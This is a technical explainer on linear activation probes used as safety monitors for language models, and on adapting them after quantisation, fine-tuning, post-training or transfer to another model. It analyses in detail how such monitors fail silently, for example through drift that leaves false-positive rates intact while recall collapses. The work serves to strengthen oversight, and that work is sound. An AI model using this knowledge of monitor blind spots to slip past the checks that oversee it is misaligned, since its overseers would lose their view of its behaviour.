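# Adapting linear safety probes to new models and deployments with little target data

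## What a linear probe reads, and what changes under it

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for some concept, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a crime or whether a reply is deceptive. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2016 to study what neural networks represent. Safety teams now use it for monitoring because the model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a second language model used as the monitor. Google runs misuse probes on its Gemini models, and the experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed that deployment.

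A developer fits a probe to one model and one collection of labelled texts, together called the source. The probe then has to work on the target, which may be a later version of that model, another model, or traffic unlike the training texts. Because its weights stay fixed, it can fail there without any visible error. Fitting a new probe is easy with plenty of labelled target texts, but developers often have little or no target data and need to know how much of the old probe they can reuse. Speaker recognition researchers, who train small classifiers on fixed voice features, have faced much the same problem since the early 2010s.

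### Activations, layers and pooling

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. This vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers up to that point have added.

A concept can be easier to read at some layers than at others. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes flag conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which requires labels. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead use the layer 60% of the way through every model, so the choice requires no tuning on the target.

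A prompt has many tokens but an alarm is based on one number, so the developer also chooses a pooling rule. Common rules use only the last token, average over all tokens, take the highest-scoring token, or compute a weighted average with learned weights (attention pooling). No rule is best in every setting. McKenzie and colleagues found that various kinds of averages worked best and that the last token consistently did poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum over tokens. Pooling also affects how a probe fails. Averaging over 10,000 tokens dilutes a harmful passage of 50, while taking the maximum makes a false alarm more likely with every extra token.

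### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Write x for the pooled activation. The probe's score is

s(x) = w·x + b

where w is a weight vector as long as the activation, w·x multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant offset. The direction of w determines which differences between activations count.

Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives ten texts the scores in the middle column.

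| Text | Score | Same score plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| harmful | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| harmless | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| harmful | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| harmful | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| harmless | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| harmful | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| harmless | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| harmless | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| harmless | −0.8 | 0.7 |

The probe raises an alarm when a text's score is at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 2.0, three of the five harmful texts raise an alarm, so recall, the share of harmful texts that raise an alarm, is 60%. One of the five harmless texts also raises an alarm, so the false-positive rate is 20%. A threshold just above 2.5 would lower the false-positive rate to zero and recall to 40%.

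AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Five harmful and five harmless texts make 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Adding 1.5 to every score, as in the last column, leaves all 25 comparisons unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.84. But at the old threshold of 2.0, the probe now flags all five harmful texts and three of the five harmless ones. A probe with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-positive rates needed in deployment. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, yet it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a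 1% false-positive rate.

### Two ways to fit the weights

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), and searches for the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ loss(s, label)

The loss for one text is −log σ(s) if it is positive and −log(1 − σ(s)) if it is negative. The first term of the objective penalises large weights, and C sets how much the data count against that penalty. Shire and Kim (2026) use this form in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They chose C by held-out AUROC, which gave 0.001 or 0.003 for every source model, far below the software's default of 1. A heavy penalty worked best with 3,200 training prompts and thousands of weights. They also rescale each entry of the activation by its mean and standard deviation on the source texts. These stored means and standard deviations are part of the probe and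 go out of date with it.

The mean-difference probe needs no search. Average the positive activations, average the negative ones, and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between the two classes' mean activations as the probe's direction. This subtraction doesn't give an offset. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) adds one afterwards by logistic regression.

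Both recipes are relatives of a third formula, linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, the matrix describing how activations of the same class vary around their average. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Marks and Tegmark explain this as stretching and squeezing the space until the within-class variation is the same in every direction, then taking the ordinary mean difference there. They also prove that if both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction.

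Data are never unlimited. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ holds about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and with fewer texts than entries it has no inverse at all. The remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a plain multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ + γτI

where τ is the average variance per entry and γ runs from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 only τI remains. Its inverse is I/τ, so w = (μ₁ − μ₀)/τ. Dividing a weight vector by a positive constant changes no ranking, so this is the mean-difference probe. Sadeghi and Becker write the same family as (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which approaches the mean difference as λ grows; their λ = τ corresponds to γ = ½.

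A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the class means differ by (2, 2), and let the within-class variance be 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Then τ = 5.

- With γ = 0 the weights are in the ratio 1 to 9. The probe nearly ignores the noisy coordinate, and for Gaussian classes its AUROC is 0.93.
- With γ = ½ the ratio is 3 to 7 and AUROC is 0.89.
- With γ = 1 the ratio is 1 to 1 and AUROC is 0.81.

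Here the true covariance is known, so any shrinkage makes the probe worse. When the covariance is estimated, some shrinkage is necessary. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a detector for harmful intent on Llama-8B has an F1 score of 61.3 with the raw inverse of the estimated covariance and 86.3 with a standard automatic choice of shrinkage. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

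How much to shrink is less settled. Sadeghi and Becker tested the family in three models for truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes had a γ of roughly ½ to ¾ and reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. However, the held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic and mean-difference probes on medical questions in several writing styles. Their average scores are nearly equal (0.721 and 0.724), but the mean difference scores 0.070 higher on the style labelled "note". A covariance estimated on the source helps only to the extent that the target varies in the same way. Marks and Tegmark worked on that assumption, applying the covariance correction only when the test statements came from the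 training dataset.

### Three changes and three kinds of damage

After a developer fits a probe, the model can stay the same while its inputs change. Users write in another language, conversations grow longer, or a new customer brings a new kind of document. The activations for these texts fall in parts of activation space that the probe's training set covered thinly.

A developer can also update the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) defines an update as any change to the weights or their numerical precision that leaves the architecture and tokenizer interface unchanged: quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits), fine-tuning, or merging fine-tuned weights into the base model. Layers and vector entries still correspond by position, so the old probe runs on the new model without raising an error. Updates can also change the inputs. Shire and Kim note that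 moving from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default block of system text to every prompt.

Activation vectors from different models don't even correspond by position. They usually differ in length. When the lengths match, as with Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, which both have 2,560 entries, entry 17 in one has no particular relation to entry 17 in the other. The old probe weights are meaningless in the new model without a mapping between the two spaces.

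After any of these changes, the direction w may no longer point from negative to positive texts. When a model is updated, the usual cause is drift, meaning that the model still separates the classes but along a different direction. Duan fitted new probes on updated models and recovered a median 98% of the lost performance. New inputs can also make w wrong, even if the model is unchanged. Marks and Tegmark found that at one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" inserted. A probe fitted on one set therefore had little signal to use on the other.

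The position and spread of the scores can move while the ranking holds. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset. On a set of safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the same probe on the same model raised alarms for 27%. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) describes a similar split for probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem: fitted on English, they still rank many problems correctly in other languages, but a given score no longer corresponds to the same success rate. Shire and Kim model this damage with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. A score x moves to

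μ_new + (x − μ_old) × σ_new/σ_old

and they found that this accounts for most of the changes in false-positive rate that they measured after real updates.

The meaning of the label can also change, and then adjusting w or b on the old labels can't fix the probe. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers, out of their main comparisons partly because the releases had changed the list of hazards. The problem is worst when the label describes the model's own behaviour. Whether a prompt contains an injected instruction doesn't depend on which model reads it, but whether the model will change its answer to please the user does. On prompts with the second kind of label, Alpman and Altun found that pairs of models agreed with a kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A probe transferred accurately to a new model would therefore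 still predict the old model's behaviour.

### A shift and a rotation in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries. Those from harmless texts form a Gaussian cloud centered at (0, 0), and those from harmful texts form one centered at (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The covariance is the identity, so every value of γ gives the same direction, and the score is the first coordinate. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate. The cases below move the clouds and leave the probe unchanged.

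| Change to the activations | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| all move by +1 along the first coordinate | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| all move by −1 along the first coordinate | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| all stretch by a factor of 1.5 from (0, 0) | 0.98 | 6% | 93% |
| all rotate by 60° around (0, 0) | 0.86 | 1% | 20% |
| all rotate by 90° around (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |

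A move along the first coordinate preserves the ranking, but the old threshold then either sends reviewers far too many harmless texts or misses most harmful ones. Changing the threshold to 3.33 for the upward move, or 1.33 for the downward one, fixes the problem completely. A move of any size along the second coordinate has no effect.

At 90°, the harmful cloud sits at (0, 3) and its scores have the same distribution as the harmless ones, so every threshold flags equal shares of both and changing the threshold doesn't help. The clouds are still as far apart as before, and reversing the rotation restores the probe's original scores exactly. The false-positive rate stays at 1% at every angle, so a developer who monitors only harmless traffic would see nothing wrong. The rate is constant because the harmless cloud is at the centre of rotation. In a real model the clouds lie away from the origin,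 and a rotation normally shifts the harmless scores too.

Real activations also differ from the example because the angle between two directions poorly predicts how much worse a probe will perform. On a task built from competition mathematics problems, Alpman and Altun found that transferred and freshly fitted probes were about 82° apart. That angle would cut AUROC to 0.61 in the example, but their transferred probes kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC, presumably because two weight vectors can differ in thousands of entries that hardly affect the scores. Checking whether a probe still works therefore requires scoring texts with it.

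### The order of work

The first step is to check the old probe on the new model. Running stored harmless texts through the model and counting how many score at or above the old threshold gives the false-positive rate without new labels. Harmless texts alone would not reveal the rotation described above, so the next step is to re-score the labelled source texts, if they were kept, and recompute AUROC and recall. If the labels describe the model's behaviour, they may not hold for the new model, and a small sample needs relabelling.

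If the probe's ranking has worsened, one option is to realign the activations without labels. This involves running a set of unlabelled anchor texts through both the old and new models, then fitting a map from each new activation back towards its old counterpart. A common choice is the Procrustes map, the rotation that best matches the two sets. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. Because the map and probe are both linear, they can be combined into one weight vector that takes no extra compute to run. This method requires paired activations from two models. When only the inputs have changed, any label-free correction has to use the mean and covariance of the new traffic.

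If the realigned probe still ranks texts badly, or the label has changed its meaning, the next step is to refit the probe on labelled target texts. A few dozen texts are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions, so the refit needs either heavy shrinkage or the old probe as a starting point.

When a probe is used as an alarm, its threshold has to be set last, once the direction is final, because realignment and re-fitting both change the scores the threshold applies to. Duan orders repairs by the resources they need and puts recalibration of the scores before any labelled re-fit. This order is sensible for someone who wants to stop at the least demanding repair that works. But Duan judges success by AUROC, which a recalibration cannot change if it keeps the scores in order.

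## When the same model is updated: re-aligning a probe without labels

After an update the old probe still runs, but it may rank texts worse than before. Duan measured how often this happens on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four kinds of probe. Three detect harmful prompts, high-stakes prompts and personal data, respectively. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal monitor, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan fitted each probe by logistic regression on at most about 600 labelled texts, using the activation of the last token of the chat-formatted prompt.

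Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model. Five quantise the weights in different ways. Three use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small matrices added to the existing weights. One of these teaches general instruction-following, one teaches refusals, and one teaches rewriting text without personal data. Three more merge these trained matrices into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trains refusals on a model already quantised to 4 bits. With six layers and five probe fits per layer, the design has 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them, because three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma.

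### What each kind of update costs

Duan counts an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more as large and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure. Every probe started at 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
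| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation does little harm here, probably because it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which keeps the activations close to where they were. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) supports this with a different measure. Quantising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits reduced the distance between harmful and harmless activations from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations, and no other concept changed by a larger percentage.

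Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights made no difference (the median paired difference was 0.0000), so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than from how the developer serves the model.

The concept matters about as much as the update. These figures average over all twelve updates, including quantisation:

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Large drops |
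|---|---|---|---|---|
| personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| high stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

The rates of large drops are higher when only fine-tuned models are counted, because quantised models account for a third of the cells but only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning, 82–86% of the personal-data probes had a large drop, compared with 8–12% of the refusal probes.

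Duan gives two reasons why the personal-data probe is fragile. Its concept is narrow, so it may depend on directions where activations vary little and that fine-tuning easily shifts. Some of the fine-tuning also retrained how the model handles personal data. The second reason can't explain much, because in Duan's repair experiments this probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including ones that only taught safety. Training a model on refusals also barely hurt the refusal probe.

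### Whether the signal moved or disappeared

Realignment can only help if the updated model still separates the classes. Duan's refitted probes, which recovered a median 98% of the loss, suggest that it usually does. That figure comes from 42 cells and measures recovery as:

(AUROC after repair − AUROC of the old probe on the updated model) / (AUROC before the update − AUROC of the old probe on the updated model)

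Repeating the safety fine-tuning with three random seeds changed the median loss by at most 0.024, so the losses did not come from one unlucky training run.

Heavier training can even make a concept easier for a probe to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares probes that distinguish true from false statements on OLMo-3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training. At every number of labels tested, probes fitted to the later checkpoints made fewer errors than probes fitted to the base model.

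*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) provides a counterexample, from a model trained to write code with reinforcement learning. During training, the old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore remained even with fresh labels, and a label-free method probably would not have removed it. This probe read a state that the model was tracking in its context, which is quite different from a safety concept, but the result is a reason not to assume that every loss is drift.

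### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the loss before scoring any text on the updated model. The predictors used the kind of update, the concept, the layer, the probe's original performance, and geometric measures such as the distance between the class means. Duan compared them with lookup tables of average losses, such as the average for a given update and layer. These tables already predicted the loss fairly well.

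For a family of updates missing from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best lookup table. For a missing concept it was 0.67 against 0.62. For a missing model it was 0.67 against 0.64, a smaller improvement than the 0.05 Duan had required in advance. There were only two models, so the predictor tested on a missing model had been trained on just one.

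If a developer can recheck only 30% of its probes, choosing them by predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods do. This is useful for a company that hosts hundreds of fine-tuned variants. A developer with one model and a few probes can more easily score the stored texts again and measure the loss directly.

### Repairs, from the cheapest up

Duan's sequence of repairs starts with the map, but re-centring and re-standardising take even less effort. Let x′ be a text's activation in the updated model. Let m and σ be the stored mean and standard deviation of each activation entry in the old model, and let m′ and σ′ be the same quantities in the updated model.

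| Repair | Score after repair | Data needed | Can it change AUROC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| re-centring | w·(x′ − m′ + m) + b | about 100 unlabelled texts | no |
| re-standardising | w·(m + σ(x′ − m′)/σ′) + b | a few hundred unlabelled texts | yes |
| mapping | w·(Ax′) + b | perhaps 1,000 unlabelled texts, run through both models | yes |
| recalibrating | a(w·x′ + b) + c, with a > 0 | enough labelled texts to fit a and c | no |
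| few-label re-fit | new weights, held close to w | dozens of labelled texts | yes |
| full re-fit | new weights | hundreds or thousands of labelled texts | yes |

**Re-centring** adds the same constant, w·(m − m′), to every score, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold and can't correct a poor ranking of texts. It needs little data because only that one number has to be estimated. With 100 harmless texts, the standard error of their average score is a tenth of the scores' standard deviation. For Gaussian scores, an error of that size changes an intended false-positive rate of 1% to between 0.8% and 1.3%. Using the same texts in both models reduces the error further, since much of the variation between texts cancels.

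The two averages have to come from data with the same proportions of harmful and harmless examples. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 3. Even if the update changed nothing, a training set that is half harmful would have a mean score of 1.5, while live traffic that is 1% harmful would have a mean of 0.03. Re-centring the traffic on the training mean would add 1.47 to every score and raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 19%.

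Shire and Kim found this problem in real models. When they re-standardised with traffic that was 1% harmful, false-positive rates were 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on another. With a balanced set like the one used to fit the probe, the rates were 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. Correcting only the mean achieved about three quarters of the improvement, although that share is well defined for only two of their seven model pairs.

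**Re-standardising** also multiplies each weight by σ/σ′ for its entry, so it can change the ranking. But it rescales each entry separately, so it can't undo a rotation, which mixes entries. In the two-dimensional example with a 60° rotation, the probe uses only the first entry, so rescaling leaves its AUROC at 0.86.

**Mapping** can undo a rotation with a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ back to its old counterpart x. Duan doesn't state the fitting method or the number of texts used. Shire and Kim tried two standard methods for fitting such a matrix. Both are simplest to write after subtracting each model's mean activation from its activations.

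Ridge regression chooses A to minimise

Σ‖x − Ax′‖² + λ‖A‖²

The Procrustes map is A = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σ x x′ᵀ. It can include a reflection as well as a rotation.

Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so A has 12.8 million. A thousand texts are few for estimating that many, but the probe uses only a small part of the matrix. With the ridge map, the score is w·(Ax′) = (Aᵀw)·x′, and the combined weights Aᵀw are exactly the ones that ridge regression finds when it predicts the old scores w·x from the new activations. The developer is therefore fitting a new probe with 3,584 weights on the updated model, using the old probe's scores in place of labels.

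The developer therefore needs only one stored score per text, not the old activations. The repaired probe also learns the old probe's mistakes. The texts should include some with high scores, because otherwise the regression has little to fit.

When texts are scarce, ridge regression shrinks the map to zero in the directions they don't cover, so the probe loses any signal there. The Procrustes map preserves all lengths, but any rotation of the uncovered directions fits the texts equally well, so the result in those directions is arbitrary.

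**Recalibrating** fits a and c to labelled scores. A **few-label re-fit** can minimise

(λ/2)‖w_new − w‖² + Σ loss(s_new, label)

so that the weights stay near the old ones unless the labels give a reason to move them. A **full re-fit** drops the old weights and starts again with ordinary logistic regression.

### How well realignment worked

Duan tested the sequence on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. A map fitted without labels repaired the probe in the other 111 (51 for personal data, 27 for harmful prompts, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal), so no cell needed a labelled re-fit. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts. Both made the probes much worse, so the improvement depends on the correspondence between the two models.

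A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This criterion is lenient. A probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 passes at 0.90, though it still misranks twice as many pairs as before the update. One that falls from 0.86 to 0.69 passes at 0.71, with only 12% of its loss recovered. In the main benchmark, 537 of the 768 large drops left AUROC at 0.70 or higher, so if Duan had applied the second condition to those probes, they would have passed without any repair.

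But the typical results are much better than the criterion requires. Realigned personal-data probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861 across updates, compared with 0.855 before updating. Probes for harmful prompts reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. For these two concepts, a stricter criterion, such as recovering 90% of the loss, would probably have changed the count only modestly.

I would give the figure of 111 out of 111 less weight than it seems to deserve, for two other reasons.

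Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, and every probe at that layer shared it, so the 111 cells contain far fewer independent successes. The criterion also does not measure recall at low false-positive rates. That recall can fall sharply while AUROC barely changes, as happened with the high-stakes probe. When Shire and Kim realigned with the ridge map and kept the old threshold, the false-positive rate differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every model pair they tried.

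### Probes carried across post-training

Post-training is a heavier form of training than LoRA. It turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model through supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then preference tuning on comparisons between replies, and often reinforcement learning.

Realignment has a more mixed record here. Shire and Kim describe *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous conference submission that carried probes through these stages in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and compared them with probes refitted at each checkpoint. Most of the performance gap between the old and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Label-free realignment closed much of that gap, but in some cases performance levelled off below that of the refitted probe, and in others the realigned probe did worse than the unchanged one.

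Both failures make sense if realignment amounts to copying the old probe's scores. When post-training makes the classes easier to separate, a refitted probe can take advantage of this but a copy can't. And when the old probe has lost little accuracy, a map estimated from limited text can add more error than it removes.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which fitted probes for whether a prompt looks like a test, also found the largest change at the first stage. In OLMo models, the probe directions after the supervised, preference and final stages were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998 between them. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, or angles of about 44° and 34°. A probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning is therefore more likely to keep working through the later stages than its distance from the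 base model would suggest.

A probe doesn't always need re-aligning, even when a base model is turned into a chat model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction between the class means rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a different benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

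Tsatsos compared these results with a prediction based on the angle alone. If the classes were round Gaussian clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 82–86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation seems to have been in directions that the probe gives little weight.

The results for privacy probes are less favourable. Shire and Kim report that Das and Fioretto moved such probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, found lower accuracy at most layers, and advised developers to retrain probes after fine-tuning. Duan also found privacy to be the most fragile concept. But accuracy depends on a cutoff, so it can fall when scores shift even if their ranking is unchanged. On the same two models, Shire and Kim's probe for harmful prompts ranked them about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.909 before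 the move and 0.913 after.

### Why the losses differ so much

After LoRA fine-tuning, the median drop in AUROC was 0.037 in Duan's cells and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's runs on Mistral-7B. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports average drops of 0.05 to 0.10 on two Qwen2.5 models. The models, datasets and training all differ, and Shire and Kim do not explain the discrepancy.

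One likely contributor is the token that the probe reads. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an old probe at two positions in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Within the user's request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts after fine-tuning. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, the probe's readings changed as refusals weakened. Duan's probes read that last token. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of prompts without a template, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message.

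Shire and Kim's own data suggest the same. When OLMo-2 went from base model to supervised fine-tuning, the AUROC of their averaged probe rose by 0.003, while that of a version reading the last template position fell by 0.048. That version also used a newly selected layer, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer whose probe only needs to judge the prompt could average over the request and perhaps avoid re-aligning the probe. Probes that have to read the model's reply can't do this, and they may be more fragile. In 12 cells where Duan compared the two, reply probes lost 0.082 and prompt probes lost 0.030.

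A probe that still works after an update may also have had little advantage over a simpler classifier to begin with. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), old probes kept an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.942 after fine-tuning on a few examples, but a classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.813.

### When realignment is worth doing

A developer who kept the labelled source texts can often skip realignment. If the labels describe the prompts, they remain valid after the update, so the developer can run the texts through the updated model and fit a new probe without relabelling. This takes about as much computation as fitting a map, and the new probe can benefit from any improvement in how the model separates the classes.

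Realignment is for cases where those labels are unavailable. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* lists the main ones: the source texts have been deleted, privacy or compliance rules prevent their transfer, or they belong to an outside vendor. In these cases, a developer can set aside a small labelled sample to compare the old probe with the realigned one, because realignment sometimes makes the probe worse.

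Developers can also build the probe so that it needs less adjustment after an update. Bakker and Louizos describe each text by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of anchor texts, and fit the probe to these angles. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and keeps the probe's weights. These probes degraded less than standard ones under both quantisation and fine-tuning. The same probe can also run on a different model, because the angles don't depend on the length of the activation vector or the order of its entries.

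## Moving a probe to a different model with unlabelled text

Copying a probe's weights to another model fails even when the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. When Bakker and Louizos copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the copies ranked texts no better than chance. But a modest amount of unlabelled text is often enough to translate the weights. Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences, and on most of their tasks the translated probes ranked texts almost as well as probes fitted on the new model with 108 to 300 labelled texts.

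### From anchor texts to a map

The procedure requires activations from both models:

1. Run each anchor text through both models, using each model's own chat format.
2. Record one activation per text from each model, at layers of similar relative depth. Alpman and Altun take the last token of the prompt.
3. Subtract each model's average anchor activation.
4. Fit a matrix A that turns each target activation x′ into an estimate of the source activation x for the same text.
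5. Combine A with the old probe weights and store the result.

The fit needs no labels because it only uses the fact that x and x′ came from the same text. The two models may split that text into different tokens, so the method pairs activations by text rather than by token. After step 5, the developer can discard A and the source model and keep only one weight vector, which has the same length as the target's activation vector and takes about 16 kilobytes for 4,096 entries.

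### Why the weights move by the transpose

Suppose source activations have n entries and target activations have m, so the target-to-source map A has n rows and m columns. As in realignment, the old weights w become w′ = Aᵀw, which has m entries. The source and target averages, μ and μ′, affect only the new offset, b′ = b + w·μ − w′·μ′. The offset doesn't change how the probe ranks inputs, and it is irrelevant if the threshold is set on target data.

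Fitting a map from source to target instead, and applying it to w as though w were an activation, can produce the wrong weights. Suppose the target stores the same two quantities as the source but with the first at ten times the scale, so x′ = (10x₁, x₂). A source probe with weights (1, 1) computes x₁ + x₂. The transpose rule gives target weights of (0.1, 1), which produce the same score. Applying the source-to-target map to the weights gives (10, 1), which computes 100x₁ + x₂, so the second quantity barely affects the score.

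The forward map is the right one for moving steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker fitted separate ridge maps in each direction on neutral text, for three models from different families. Probes moved by the transpose rule kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probes for truthfulness and sentiment. (Above-chance AUROC is AUROC minus 0.5, so a moved probe that performs at chance keeps 0%.) Steering vectors moved by the forward map usually kept less of their effect. If the map is a rotation, the transpose rule and the forward map give the same vector, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

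### Deriving the Procrustes map

The formula for the Procrustes map comes from finding the rotation A that minimises

Σ‖x − Ax′‖², subject to AᵀA = I

where the sum runs over the centred anchors. For one anchor,

‖x − Ax′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax′‖² − 2x·(Ax′)

A rotation preserves lengths, so ‖Ax′‖ equals ‖x′‖ and only the last term depends on A. The task is then to maximise

Σ x·(Ax′) = trace(AᵀC), with C = Σ x x′ᵀ

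C records how each source entry varies together with each target entry. Its singular value decomposition is C = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, s₂ and so on. Substituting this gives

trace(AᵀUSVᵀ) = trace(QS) = Σ qᵢᵢsᵢ, with Q = VᵀAᵀU

Q is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Q the identity matrix and gives

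A = UVᵀ

Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. It works for any two sets of paired activations, including two sets from the same model. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) pairs texts with their translations and rotates the activations for other languages onto the English ones.

The 60° rotation from the two-dimensional example shows the calculation. Take four anchors whose source activations are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the target, the first becomes (1, 1.73), the third becomes (−0.87, 0.5), and the other two are their negatives. Then

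C = [4, 6.93; −1.73, 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. Its decomposition is

U = [1, 0; 0, 1], S = [8, 0; 0, 2], Vᵀ = [0.5, 0.87; −0.87, 0.5]

so A = UVᵀ is the rotation by 60° in the opposite direction. The old probe had weights (1, 0), and the transpose rule turns them into (0.5, 0.87). The centre of the harmful texts, which was at (3, 0) in the source, sits at (1.5, 2.6) in the target. The old weights score it 1.5 and the new ones score it 3, as in the source. AUROC returns from 0.86 to 0.98.

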